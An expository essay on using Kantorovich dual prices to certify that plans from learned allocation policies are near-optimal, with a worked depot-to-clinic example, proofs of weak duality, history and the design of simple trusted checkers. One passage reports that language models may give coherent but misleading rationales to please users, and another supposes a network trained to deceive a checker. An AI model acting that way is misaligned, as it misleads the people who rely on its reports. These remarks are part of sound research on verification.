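# Kantorovich dual potentials as certificates of optimality for learned allocation policies

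## Allocation plans, learned policies and the argument to be tested

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving things to where people need them at the lowest total cost. Its simplest case, the transportation problem, has a list of sources with fixed supplies, a list of destinations with fixed demands, and a cost for carrying one unit from each source to each destination. Kantorovich duality, named after the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, assigns a price to every source and every destination. If the prices obey a simple rule, they give a lower bound on the cost of any allocation. Anyone can use this bound to judge an allocation without knowing how it was produced. Whether people can rely on it when the allocation comes from a trained neural network is a newer and harder question.

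Fahli and Galichon (2026), in *Optimal Transport in Economics*, trace the allocation problem from Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move soil from excavations to fills, through Soviet railway planning to the wartime allocation of Allied merchant ships, on which Tjalling Koopmans worked. Kantorovich and Koopmans shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics. Prices entered the theory early, as a way to check plans. Kantorovich (1942), in *On the Translocation of Masses*, proved that a plan is cheapest exactly when there is a set of numbers, which he called a potential, that fits it in a particular way. He described the theorem as "a convenient method of checking whether a given translocation of masses is minimal". He first proposed using it for sending railway carriages of goods from production sites to consumers.

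For most of this history, a person or a program following a known method drew up the plan. Fahli and Galichon point out that digital platforms now use algorithms to match riders with drivers, route vehicles and allocate scarce capacity, and that some of these algorithms are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training. Nobody can tell from a network's weights why it sent twenty boxes down one road and none down another, but Kantorovich's check does not require knowing this.

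### Two depots and three clinics

Suppose a health agency stores 30 units of a medicine in depot A and 50 in depot B. Clinic X needs 20 units, and clinics Y and Z need 30 each, so total supply and total demand are both 80. A neural network trained on past orders returns the following shipments.

| | Clinic X | Clinic Y | Clinic Z | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot A | 10 units at 4 each | 0 units at 6 each | 20 units at 9 each | 30 |
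| Depot B | 10 units at 5 each | 30 units at 3 each | 10 units at 8 each | 50 |
| Demand | 20 | 30 | 30 | 80 |

The bill is 40 + 180 + 50 + 90 + 80 = 440. An auditor who has the table and the bill, but cannot read the network, must judge whether 440 is a good total.

The six quantities in the table, including the zero from A to Y, make up a plan, which is one complete allocation. The network is a policy, a rule that returns a plan for each situation. Tomorrow the depots will hold different stocks and the policy will return a different plan, so an auditor who approves today's plan has not yet assessed tomorrow's.

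Finding the cheapest plan is a linear program, a problem in which one minimises or maximises a weighted sum of quantities subject to conditions that are themselves equations or inequalities between weighted sums. Write $P_{ij}$ for the amount going from depot $i$ to clinic $j$, $c_{ij}$ for the unit cost of that route, $a_i$ for the depot's supply and $b_j$ for the clinic's demand. The problem is

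$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}P_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=b_j,\quad P_{ij}\ge 0.$$

The sum on the left is the objective, here the total bill. The constraints on the right require that each depot ship exactly what it holds, each clinic receive exactly what it needs, and no shipment be negative. A plan that meets all of them is feasible. Adding up the rows and columns confirms that the network's plan is feasible, but so are infinitely many others.

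The linear model assumes that doubling a shipment doubles its cost, so there are no bulk discounts, and it allows fractions of a unit. It also allows a source to split its stock among several destinations, as depot B does, which Monge had not allowed. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a textbook by Gabriel Peyré and Marco Cuturi, presents this splitting as Kantorovich's key idea because it turns a hard search over one-to-one assignments into a linear program.

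The auditor could solve the linear program and compare the solution with the policy's plan. For two depots and three clinics she should, and standard software can handle far larger transportation problems. But organisations tend to use learned policies where exact solution is slow or difficult. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of large power networks, whose operators must re-solve a dispatch problem many times as conditions change and may find conventional solvers too slow. The auditor would also have to trust the solver's output, so she would be better off with something she can check herself.

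### Four ways of judging the bill

Comparing the policy with the method it replaced gives a saving that depends on that method, even though the network's plan stays the same. Suppose a clerk used to split every clinic's order between the depots in proportion to their stock. That costs 467.50, and the policy saves about 6%. A clerk who sends all of A's stock to Y spends 520, so the policy saves 15%. A clerk who works through the clinics alphabetically, shipping from A until A is empty and then from B, spends 440, and the policy saves nothing.

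Comparisons of this kind can still be excellent evidence of whether a new system improves on an old one. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Sierra Leone uses to distribute free medicines to its clinics. A machine-learning model forecasts demand at each facility, and a linear program then divides the central stock to minimise the expected shortfall. In 2023 the national supplies agency introduced the system in 5 of 16 districts, selected at random, and kept its existing spreadsheet-based procedure in the other 11. Consumption of the allocated products in the five districts was an estimated 19% higher than it would have been without the system. This is convincing evidence that the new system beat the old one, which is what the government wanted to know. But the trial doesn't show how much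 more a perfect division of the same stock would have achieved, and its result is compatible with a further improvement of either 1% or 40%.

A learned solver can beat a weak baseline by a wide margin and still have much room to improve. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested learned solvers on tasks including the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The neural solver DIFUSCO had an average gap of 4.19% to the best known tours, compared with 20.09% for its underlying heuristic without the neural component. The best classical solver had a gap of 0.03% on the same problems.

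Many of the harder problems in *FrontierCO* have no known optimum, so the percentages are measured against the best known solution. On one set of vehicle-routing problems, an agent built on a language model outperformed the leading hand-designed solver. When the leading solver can be beaten, a small gap to it is poor evidence of a small gap to the optimum.

The auditor could also try to beat the plan herself. She could have A supply 10 more units to X and B 10 fewer, which saves 1 per unit. To keep the depots' totals right, B would then supply 10 more units to Z and A 10 fewer, which saves another 1 per unit. The new plan costs 420, so the policy wasted at least 20. But this exchange doesn't show that the policy wasted at most 20, and neither would failed attempts to find another, unless she had covered every possible exchange.

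Schrijver recounts in *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems* how A. N. Tolstoi planned Soviet rail freight in 1930. Tolstoi worked out by hand how 10 sources should supply 68 destinations. He then looked for improving exchanges around a number of loops in the network, found none, and declared his plan the minimum. Modern software confirms that his total of 395,052 kiloton-kilometres is optimal. But Schrijver also shows that worse plans, with totals of up to 397,226, have no improving exchange among the loops Tolstoi considered. A plan that passed his check could therefore have been at most about half a percent worse than the optimum, but he had no way of knowing that the gap was so small.

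Developers usually report a policy's average performance over test cases. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that quality guarantees for optimization proxies, neural networks trained to return near-optimal solutions to a family of problems, had "remained largely empirical". An average doesn't show how losses are distributed across cases. A policy that is optimal on 99 days and 50% too expensive on the hundredth has the same average excess, 0.5%, as one that overspends by 0.5% every day. The difference matters a good deal if the hundredth day falls during an epidemic.

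An average gap also describes only the cases it was measured on. LEHD, another neural solver in the *FrontierCO* tests, had reported a gap of 0.72% on a standard benchmark of synthetic travelling salesman problems. On new problems of varying size and structure, its gap was 10% on the easier set and 77% on the harder one, a deterioration that the benchmark result did not indicate. Some of the 77% reflects a failure to answer, since LEHD returned nothing within the hour on the largest problem and the scoring counts a missing answer as a gap of 100%. Feng and colleagues attribute much of the deterioration to the earlier practice of training and testing on problems of the same fixed size. Newer solvers may well perform better.

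The remaining option is to ask the policy to explain its plan. If it is a language model, or has one attached, the explanation might be that B fills all of Y's order because B to Y is the cheapest route on the list, and that the two depots share the remaining clinics to spread the load. This explanation reads well, and it is correct about the route and the depots, but the plan costs at least 20 more than necessary.

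Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody observes the process directly and the proxies researchers use instead can disagree.

 

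*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to doubt models' accounts of themselves, including that language models have no access to the internal processes behind their outputs and may offer coherent but misleading rationales to please the user. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a partial test that replaces a step in the stated reasoning with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.

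Even if an explanation passed every such test, the auditor would know only how the policy arrived at 440. The explanation can be accurate even when the rule it describes is a poor one.

### The argument in five premises

The auditor lacks a lower bound on the cost of every feasible plan. If she knew that every feasible plan costs at least 410, she could conclude that the policy's plan costs at most 30 more than an optimal one. Her own exchange already shows that it costs at least 20 more. Valid dual prices provide such a lower bound, called the dual bound.

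"Near-optimal" also needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the agency tolerates a 5% excess over the cheapest possible plan. Then a bill of 440 passes if the auditor can prove a lower bound of at least about 419 on the cost of every plan. She already has a plan that costs 420, so no valid lower bound can exceed 420, and the one she needs must lie between about 419 and 420.

Suppose a policy's bills fall within the agreed tolerance of the dual bound. The argument that this certifies the policy has five premises.

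1. The allocation is feasible. It ships the available supplies, meets the stated demands and obeys every other constraint. A plan that leaves clinic Z short may be cheap for that reason alone.
2. The prices are valid. On each route, the depot's price and the clinic's price add up to no more than the unit cost of that route.
3. The check covers the decisions that matter. Either someone checks each plan before the trucks leave, or a proof covers every situation in which the agency will use the policy.
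4. The bound lies close enough to the optimum to be informative. "No plan costs less than zero" is a true floor for the clinics, and a useless one.
5. The recorded costs and quantities are the ones that matter. Carrying a unit from A to X really costs 4, and the 20 units on X's order are what its patients need.

The conclusion is that the policy is near-optimal, whatever its internal reasoning.

If a plan is feasible and the prices are valid, the plan's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by no more than it exceeds the bound. This result applies to a single plan, and the premise about coverage extends it to a policy. A tight bound lets a good policy pass, whereas with a loose one the auditor could not tell it from a bad policy. The records must be accurate for the result to apply to actual clinics and actual money.

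None of the premises refers to the network's weights, its training data or its account of itself, so the same plans would receive the same certificate if a clerk had chosen them by drawing lots.

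## How dual prices bound the cost of every plan

The auditor needs a lower bound of at least about 419 on the cost of every feasible plan. She can get one by assigning prices of 0 to depot A, −1 to depot B, 4 to clinics X and Y, and 9 to clinic Z. These prices are valid if the depot and clinic prices on each route add up to no more than the route's unit cost, which she can check with six additions.

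| Route | Depot price + clinic price | Unit cost | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to X | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A to Y | 0 + 4 = 4 | 6 | 2 |
| A to Z | 0 + 9 = 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B to X | −1 + 4 = 3 | 5 | 2 |
| B to Y | −1 + 4 = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B to Z | −1 + 9 = 8 | 8 | 0 |

The slack is the unit cost minus the sum of the two prices. The auditor multiplies each depot's price by its stock and each clinic's price by its order, then adds the results: 0 × 30 − 1 × 50 + 4 × 20 + 4 × 30 + 9 × 30 = 420. No feasible plan costs less than this. The policy's plan costs 440, so it is at most 20 too expensive, or 4.8% of 420, and it passes the agency's 5% test. The auditor had already found a plan that costs 420, so she also knows that the loss is exactly 20.

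### Why no plan can undercut the bound

Write $f_i$ for the price of depot $i$ and $g_j$ for the price of clinic $j$. The prices are valid if $f_i+g_j\le c_{ij}$ for every pair. Now take any feasible plan $P$. Its shipments are never negative, so multiplying both sides by a shipment preserves the inequality:

$$(f_i+g_j)\,P_{ij}\le c_{ij}P_{ij}.$$

Adding this up over all routes gives

$$\sum_{i,j} f_iP_{ij}+\sum_{i,j} g_jP_{ij}\le\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}P_{ij}.$$

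The right-hand side is the bill. In the first sum on the left, $f_i$ multiplies everything that depot $i$ ships, and in a feasible plan that is $a_i$. In the second, $g_j$ multiplies everything that clinic $j$ receives, which is $b_j$. Hence

$$\sum_i f_ia_i+\sum_j g_jb_j\le\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}P_{ij}.$$

This is weak duality. The plan has dropped out of the left-hand side, which is why one number can bound infinitely many plans.

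The proof uses feasibility twice, once for the signs of the shipments and once for their totals. A plan that violates the totals can cost less than the bound. If the policy left out its 10 units from B to Z, the cost would fall to 360, and the prices would not reveal the omission.

The validity rule involves only prices and unit costs, so valid prices remain valid when supplies or demands change. Suppose that tomorrow A holds 10 units and B holds 70. Today's prices then give a bound of 400. The cheapest plan for those stocks costs 420, so the bound is still true but no longer tight.

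Prices can also be loose from the start. If the auditor sets both depots at 0 and each clinic at the cost of its cheapest route, she gets 4 for X, 3 for Y and 8 for Z. These prices are valid too, but their total is only 410, so they show only that the policy's plan costs at most 30, or 7.3%, more than the optimum. That is not enough for a 5% tolerance. The plan is still within 5% of the optimum, but the auditor can't prove it with these prices.

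### Where the loss sits

Weak duality comes from an inequality, but the difference between the two sides has an exact form. Subtracting the bound from the bill and collecting the terms route by route gives

$$\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}P_{ij}-\Big(\sum_i f_ia_i+\sum_j g_jb_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,(c_{ij}-f_i-g_j).$$

The duality gap equals the sum, over all routes, of the shipment times the slack. This equality holds for any prices. When the prices are valid, no term in the sum is negative, so an apparent gain on one route can't offset a loss on another.

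The policy uses five routes, and four of them have no slack. On the fifth, B to X, it ships 10 units at a slack of 2 per unit, which accounts for the whole gap of 20. The auditor has found the mistake without trying any exchanges. She also knows that any feasible plan that sends $x$ units from B to X costs at least $420+2x$, however it arranges the rest, which she could not have learned from any exchange.

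The accuracy of this diagnosis depends on the prices. At the cruder prices, the routes from A to Z and from B to X each have a slack of 1, so the gap of 30 splits into 20 for A to Z and 10 for B to X. This attributes most of the gap to A to Z, although the plan that costs 420 also sends 10 units that way. The gap combines the policy's true loss of 20 with a shortfall of 10 in the bound, and the slacks alone don't separate the two.

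If the gap is zero, every term on the right must be zero, so every route in use has zero slack, a condition called complementary slackness. A feasible plan and valid prices that satisfy it are both optimal, because no feasible plan can cost less than the bound and no valid prices can give a bound above the plan's cost. The auditor's improved plan sends 20 units from A to X, 10 from A to Z, 30 from B to Y and 20 from B to Z. All four routes have zero slack, so 420 is the lowest possible cost. The routes from A to Y and from B to X have positive slack, so no optimal plan uses them. The other four routes can meet the totals in only one way, so this plan is the only optimal one.

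### The numbers read as prices

Adding 1 to both depot prices and subtracting 1 from all three clinic prices changes none of the sums in the table. It doesn't change the bound either, since total supply equals total demand. The new prices are 1 for A, 0 for B, 3 for X and Y, and 8 for Z.

Suppose a haulier offers to take over the whole job, charging 1 for each unit she collects from A, nothing for collection from B, 3 for each unit she delivers to X or Y, and 8 for each unit she delivers to Z. Her total charge per unit on any route is no more than the agency would pay to carry the unit itself. Her bill is 420 whichever routes she uses, so the agency's own plan can't cost less than that. The dual problem is to find the rates that earn the haulier the most money without exceeding the agency's cost on any route.

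The prices can also be read as the value of the medicine at each place. If we reverse the sign of the original depot prices, a unit is worth 0 at A, 1 at B, 4 at X and Y, and 9 at Z. A trader who buys a unit at B and sells it at X gains 3 but pays 5 for transport, so she loses 2. None of the six possible trades makes a profit, and the four trades in the optimal plan break even.

These values describe the effect of small changes in the problem. A unit is worth 1 more at B than at A because moving one unit of stock from A to B, before anything is sent to the clinics, lowers the minimum transport cost from 420 to 419. Each of the first ten units moved saves 1. After that, A has nothing left to send to Z, and moving an eleventh unit raises the cost by 1. The values reflect only transport costs. A unit is worth more at Z than at X because Z is more expensive to reach, whether or not its patients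 need the medicine more urgently.

*Duality for Borel measurable cost functions* (Beiglböck and Schachermayer, 2008) interprets the slack as a subsidy. In its example, the authorities in Paris want the city's bakeries to keep delivering croissants to the same cafés, although a cheaper arrangement exists. They must pay the bakers and café owners enough to remove any incentive to reroute. The least they can pay is exactly the excess cost of the old arrangement, and a subsidy equal to the slack at optimal prices achieves this minimum. If the health agency paid hauliers 2 per unit on the routes from A to Y and from B to X, every feasible plan would cost the hauliers a net 420. They would have no reason to abandon the policy's plan, and the agency would pay 10 × 2 = 20 in subsidies.

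### Choosing prices with the c-transform

Given the depots' prices, it is easy to work out the best prices for the clinics. The price of clinic $j$ must not exceed $c_{ij}-f_i$ for any depot $i$, so the highest valid price is the smallest of these differences:

$$g_j=\min_i\,(c_{ij}-f_i).$$

This price is the c-transform of the depot prices. It is the highest price that satisfies the rule on every route, so it gives the strongest bound for those depot prices.

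Since shifting all the prices together makes no difference, the auditor can leave A at 0 and vary only the price of B.

| Price of B | X | Y | Z | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 400 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 410 |
| −1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 420 |
| −2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 400 |
| −3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 380 |

Every row gives a valid lower bound, though a poor guess for B makes the bound lower. The guess could come from yesterday's solution, a clerk or a neural network. The bound will still be valid as long as the c-transform uses the right costs and takes the minimum over all the depots.

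The transform also works in the other direction and gives the highest valid depot prices for given clinic prices. Alternating between the two directions can stall before it reaches the best bound. From clinic prices of 4, 3 and 8, the reverse transform returns depot prices of 0 and 0, which are the ones the auditor started with. Her bound stays at 410, because reaching 420 requires her to lower the price of B and raise the prices of Y and Z in the same step. A good search method has to allow such combined changes, but checking its result is as simple as before.

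### How Kantorovich came to the criterion

Kantorovich's first dual prices came from a production problem, which he describes in *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939). A laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust had asked his institute in Leningrad how to get the largest output in fixed proportions from eight peeling machines that worked at different speeds on five kinds of wood. He calculated that the textbook approach of comparing all the candidate solutions would have required solving about a billion systems of equations. Instead, he assigned each product a number, which he called a resolving multiplier, and adjusted the five numbers until they yielded a solution. This plan produced about 5% more than giving every machine the same mix of work.

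In a smaller example from the same work, a workshop makes an article out of two parts. In a day its milling machines can make 30 of the first part or 60 of the second, its lathes 60 or 90, and its automatic lathe 30 or 80. If the first part has a value of 2 and the second a value of 1, a complete article is worth 3. However the machines divide their day, the milling machines can produce parts worth at most 60, the lathes 120, and the automatic lathe 80. The total is at most 260, so no plan can make more than 86⅔ articles. Kantorovich's plan makes 86, whereas a plan in which every machine produces equal numbers of both parts makes 77. Because this problem maximises output, the dual bound is a ceiling instead of a floor. Other multipliers give higher ceilings. If both parts have a value of 1, for example, the ceiling is 115.

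Kantorovich saw that such a solution is much easier to check than to find. Finding one could take five or six hours, but he wrote that an engineer could leave that work to a computational assistant and then use the multipliers to check the answer in 10 or 15 minutes. The multipliers thus act as a certificate, meaning data that let someone confirm a result without trusting whoever produced it. He also observed that they can be used to estimate the loss from a given departure from the best plan, which is how the auditor uses them. *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming*, by Van de Panne and Rahnama, shows that his procedure for finding plans is equivalent to a version of the simplex method, which later became the standard way of solving linear programs.

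The 1942 note applies the idea to transport. Kantorovich writes $r(x,y)$ for the work of moving a unit of mass from $x$ to $y$. He calls a plan "potential" if there is a function $U$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$|U(x)-U(y)|\le r(x,y)\ \text{ for all } x,y,\qquad U(y)-U(x)=r(x,y)\ \text{ wherever mass moves from } x \text{ to } y.$$

In the clinic example, $U$ is the value of the medicine at each place, which is 0 and 1 at the depots and 4, 4 and 9 at the clinics. The first condition includes the validity rule, with $f=-U$ at the sources and $g=U$ at the destinations. The second is complementary slackness. Kantorovich's theorem states that a plan is minimal if and only if it is potential. His proof that a potential plan is minimal is the weak duality argument with integrals in place of sums.

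To prove the converse, Kantorovich builds $U$ from the plan, and the same construction tests whether a plan is optimal. The auditor can apply it to the plan that costs 420. She sets A to 0 and follows the routes in use. A to X costs 4, so X gets 4, and A to Z costs 9, so Z gets 9. B to Z costs 8, so B gets 1, and B to Y costs 3, so Y gets 4. She then checks the two unused routes. The values differ by 4 between A and Y, where carriage costs 6, and by 3 between B and X, where it costs 5. Neither difference exceeds the cost of carriage, so the plan is optimal.

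The same procedure fails on the policy's plan. X again gets 4 and Z gets 9, but B supplies both. Its route to Z requires a value of 1 at B, while its route to X requires 4 − 5 = −1. The two values differ by 2, which is the saving per unit from exchanging shipments around the loop from A to X to B to Z and back. Kantorovich wrote that when the construction fails, "one will discover a method of lowering the translocation work". Tolstoi had to inspect loops one at a time, but a potential that passes the test rules out every improving loop at once, because the values cancel around any closed path.

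The theorem as printed is slightly too general. Kantorovich allows $r$ to be any continuous non-negative function. For such $r$, a potential plan is minimal, but a minimal plan need not be potential. For example, suppose the work is the square of the distance and one unit must move from 0 to 1 on a line segment. There is only one plan, so it is minimal. If the segment is divided into $n$ equal steps, the first condition limits the change in $U$ to $1/n^2$ per step, and so to $1/n$ in total. This holds for every $n$, so $U$ is constant and can't rise by 1 as the second condition requires. The theorem does hold when $r$ is a distance, which is how Vershik states it in *Kantorovich Metric*. Other costs need separate prices for sources and destinations. In this example, $f(x)=x^2-2x$ and $g(y)=y^2$ work, because the slack is then $2x(1-y)$, which is never negative on the segment and is zero on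 the route from 0 to 1.

Kantorovich's note didn't offer an efficient way to find a good plan, as A. Charnes pointed out in his foreword to the 1958 reprint. By then, Kantorovich and his pupil M. K. Gavurin had developed such a method, based on potentials. According to Vershik, Soviet censorship of anything that touched on economics delayed their paper until 1949.

### When a route has a limited capacity

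Real allocation problems have constraints beyond the totals. Suppose the only van between A and X can carry 10 units a day. The bound of 420 still holds, because the limit only removes plans. But X must now get at least 10 units from B, and each of those units adds at least 2 to that bound, so no permitted plan costs less than 440. The policy's plan, which was wasteful without the limit, is now optimal, but its gap under the old prices is still 20.

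Korman, McCann and Seis (2014), in *Dual potentials for capacity constrained optimal transport*, study the dual problem for limits of this kind. The prices may now exceed the cost of a route, but each excess reduces the bound in proportion to the capacity $h_{ij}$ of the route:

$$\sum_i f_ia_i+\sum_j g_jb_j-\sum_{i,j}h_{ij}\max(0,\ f_i+g_j-c_{ij}).$$

If the auditor raises the price of X from 4 to 6, the total of the prices rises to 460. The prices on the route from A to X now exceed its cost by 2, and since the route has a capacity of 10, the auditor subtracts 2 × 10 = 20. Prices don't exceed costs on any other route, so the bound is 440, which equals the cost of the policy's plan, and the plan passes with no gap. The excess of 2 is the value of extra van space, because the minimum total cost would fall by 2 if the van could carry one more unit.

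### Continuous supply and demand

Supplies and demands don't always come as lists. Patients may be spread over a whole region, or a planner may want to allow for every possible level of demand. Kantorovich's note already covers such cases by using measures, which assign an amount of mass to each region instead of each point. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of supply and $\nu$ the distribution of demand, each with a total of 1. A plan is a measure $\pi$ on pairs $(x,y)$ that has $\mu$ as its total over destinations and $\nu$ as its total over sources. Prices become functions $\varphi$ and $\psi$, and they are valid if $\varphi(x)+\psi(y)\le c(x,y)$ everywhere. Weak duality takes one line:

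$$\int\varphi\,d\mu+\int\psi\,d\nu=\int\big(\varphi(x)+\psi(y)\big)\,d\pi(x,y)\le\int c\,d\pi.$$

The gap is again the slack multiplied by the mass that moves, $\int(c-\varphi-\psi)\,d\pi$. The c-transform becomes $\psi(y)=\inf_x\,(c(x,y)-\varphi(x))$, with an infimum (the greatest lower bound) instead of a minimum because there may be no smallest value.

For finite lists of sources and destinations with finite costs and equal total supply and demand, the best bound always equals the optimal cost, a property called strong duality, and both an optimal plan and optimal prices exist. Kantorovich gave a geometric proof of the corresponding result for his production problem in 1939. The outputs that the machines can achieve form a convex body, one without dents or holes, and the outputs at least as good as the best achievable one form another. The two bodies touch but don't overlap, so a plane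 fits between them, and its coefficients are the multipliers.

With measures, strong duality needs a condition on the cost, and a standard one is that the cost is bounded below and lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity means that the cost at a point never lies above the limit of its values nearby, so it can drop at a single point but not spike there. Beiglböck and Schachermayer prove that duality also holds for non-negative costs with any kind of jump if the cost is measurable (a very mild requirement), is finite for almost every pair, and gives at least one plan a finite total. They also show that duality can fail when the cost is not lower semicontinuous and is infinite on a large set of pairs.

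Strong duality doesn't guarantee that a cheapest plan exists. In one of Beiglböck and Schachermayer's examples, supply and demand are both uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the cost is the squared distance, except that leaving mass exactly where it is costs 1. A planner can bring the total cost as close to 0 as she likes by shifting everything by a tiny amount, but no plan costs exactly 0. Setting all prices to zero gives the best lower bound, which is 0. An optimal plan does exist whenever the cost is lower semicontinuous and the optimal value is finite, as *A generalized dual maximizer for the Monge–Kantorovich transport problem* (2010) notes.

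Optimal prices are guaranteed to exist only under further conditions. Beiglböck and Schachermayer cite a theorem by Luigi Ambrosio and Aldo Pratelli for finite, lower semicontinuous costs. It guarantees optimal prices with finite integrals if a positive share of the sources have a finite average cost to the destinations, and a positive share of the destinations have a finite average cost from the sources. Without such a condition, these prices may not exist even when the cost is the squared distance on a line. The natural candidates can have infinite or undefined integrals, although their sum still has a meaningful integral along a plan. For problems with capacity limits, Korman and colleagues prove the bound in a few lines and devote most of their paper to proving that optimal prices exist. Their existence proof assumes that the data are continuous and strictly positive, and that the problem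 would remain feasible if all the capacities shrank by some common factor.

Sometimes no optimal prices exist, even in this looser sense. In a counterexample by Beiglböck and Schachermayer, supply and demand are again uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Moving mass from $x$ to $y$ has infinite cost if $x<y$ and costs $1-\sqrt{x-y}$ otherwise. Staying put therefore costs 1, and moving left costs less. But if some mass moved left, other mass would have to move right to restore the uniform distribution, so the only plan with finite cost leaves everything in place, and the optimal cost is 1. The cost function is lower semicontinuous, so strong duality holds and valid prices can give lower bounds arbitrarily close to 1.

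Suppose that some prices reached 1. By complementary slackness, $\varphi(y)+\psi(y)=1$ at almost every point. Validity requires $\varphi(x)+\psi(y)\le1-\sqrt{x-y}$ whenever $x>y$. Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\le-\sqrt{x-y}.$$

So $\varphi$ falls by at least $\sqrt{d}$ over any distance $d$. Over $n$ equal steps across the interval, it falls by at least $n\sqrt{1/n}=\sqrt n$. Since $n$ can be arbitrarily large, $\varphi$ would have to fall by an infinite amount, which is impossible if prices are finite. *On the Duality Theory for the Monge-Kantorovich Transport Problem* (2010) discusses a related example by Ambrosio and Pratelli, also with a lower semicontinuous cost, in which no measurable functions are optimal prices.

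None of this affects the auditor's use of prices. Weak duality doesn't require a cheapest plan, optimal prices or a continuous cost. It needs a feasible plan and valid prices with finite integrals. In the counterexample she can take any number $K$ of at least ½ and set

$$\varphi(x)=-Kx,\qquad \psi(y)=Ky+1-\frac{1}{4K}.$$

The dual prices are valid because $1-\sqrt d+Kd$ is at least $1-1/(4K)$ for every distance $d$. Integrating them cancels the terms multiplied by $K$ and leaves $1-1/(4K)$ as a lower bound on the cost of every plan. With $K=25$ the bound is 0.99, which certifies that leaving everything in place costs at most about 1% more than the optimum.

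## Whether the prices are valid, and who has to be trusted

The auditor in the clinic example chose her own prices and did the six additions herself. An agency with thousands of routes will usually get its prices from another source, perhaps a commercial solver, the vendor of the policy or even the network that produced the plan. Any of these sources may supply wrong prices. The vendor also has a motive to overstate the bound, because a higher bound makes the policy look better. The auditor therefore needs a check that works even if the supplier of the prices was careless or dishonest.

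### An untrusted producer and a trusted checker

A certifying algorithm is a program that supplies evidence for its own answers. *GraphTrials* (2024) sets out the definition that McConnell and colleagues popularised. For an input $x$, the program returns an output $y$ and a witness $w$. A program called the checker then carries out a test $W(x,y,w)$, which is true only if $y$ is a correct output for $x$. The test must be easy to carry out, and there must be a simple proof that passing it implies a correct output.

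In an allocation problem, the input is the supplies, demands and costs, the output is the plan, and the witness is the prices. The claim is that the plan costs at most 5% more than the cheapest one. Weak duality proves this claim whenever the checker accepts, but a plan the checker rejects may still be good. The auditor's cruder prices, for example, gave a lower bound of 410, which was too low for the checker to accept a plan that was within the tolerance.

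Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that a checker is usually much simpler than the algorithm it checks, and that the user has to trust only the checker. For $m$ sources and $n$ destinations, the checker does the following.

| Task | Work | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| No shipment is negative | $mn$ comparisons | 6 |
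| Each source and destination has the right total | $m+n$ sums | 5 |
| The two prices on each route add up to no more than its cost | $mn$ additions and comparisons | 6 |
| The bill | $mn$ multiplications | 6 |
| The bound | $m+n$ multiplications | 5 |

Checking validity thus takes one comparison per depot-clinic pair. With 1,000 depots and 10,000 clinics, that is ten million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. The checker must read the costs from the agency's own records, because a vendor who could edit the costs could make any prices valid.

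A correct checker will reject a bad plan whatever prices come with it. This holds even if the same network produced both the plan and the prices, and even if its developers trained it to deceive the checker. A dishonest producer can withhold good prices, but then its plan won't be certified.

The checker still has to be correct. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) repeats McConnell and colleagues' advice that a checker should either be logically simple or be formally verified, meaning that a machine-checked proof shows it meets its specification. The paper's own checker computes its most complicated parts by brute force, which makes it slower but easier to inspect. A transport checker needs little more than two nested loops. Alkassar and colleagues show how to verify checkers completely, using one tool to prove the code correct and another to prove the mathematics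 behind it. They apply the method to typical examples from LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms.

### One wrong price

Suppose the vendor raises Z's price from 9 to 9.6 and leaves the others alone. Z needs 30 units, so the total rises by 18 to 438. The policy's bill of 440 now appears to be at most 2, or 0.5%, above the optimum, when the true excess is 20. The new total is still below the bill, so the error shows up only when the prices on each route are compared with its cost. The prices add up to 9.6 on the route from A to Z, which costs 9, and to 8.6 on the route from B to Z, which costs 8.

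The damage has a limit. If the prices on every route exceed the cost by at most $\delta$, the weak duality argument gives

$$\sum_i f_ia_i+\sum_j g_jb_j\le\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}P_{ij}+\delta\sum_i a_i.$$

Here $\delta$ is 0.6 and the total supply is 80, so the false bound is at most 48 too high. Subtracting 0.6 from both depot prices makes all the prices valid again and gives a bound of 438 − 48 = 390. This bound is true but weaker than the auditor's crude one, because the repair lowers the depot price of every unit of stock to correct an error in one clinic's price.

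A c-transform can give a better bound than uniform subtraction. If the auditor keeps the depot prices of 0 and −1 and recomputes the clinic prices, Z's price returns to 9 and the bound to 420. If she distrusts the depot prices, she can keep the clinic prices, including the 9.6, and recompute the depot prices as −0.6 and −1.6, which again gives a bound of 390. Recomputing the clinic prices from those depot prices gives 4.6, 4.6 and 9.6 and brings the bound back to 420. Each transform takes one pass over the pairs, as does finding the worst violation. Uniform subtraction therefore makes sense mainly when she knows a limit on the violation without checking every pair.

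Skipping depots in the c-transform can make the bound invalid. The price of Y should be the smaller of 6 − 0 = 6, from depot A, and 3 + 1 = 4, from depot B. A program that looked only at A would set it to 6 and report a bound of 480. The error is visible here because the policy's real plan costs 440, and a valid lower bound can't exceed the cost of a real plan. But the price is too high only for the route from B to Y, so an auditor who checked three of the six routes at random would miss the error half the time.

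Looking only at B sets X's price to 6 and gives a total of 460, which is also too high. The minimum over some of the depots can never be lower than the minimum over all of them, so averaging the totals from different subsets doesn't remove the error.

### The same mistake in neural optimal transport

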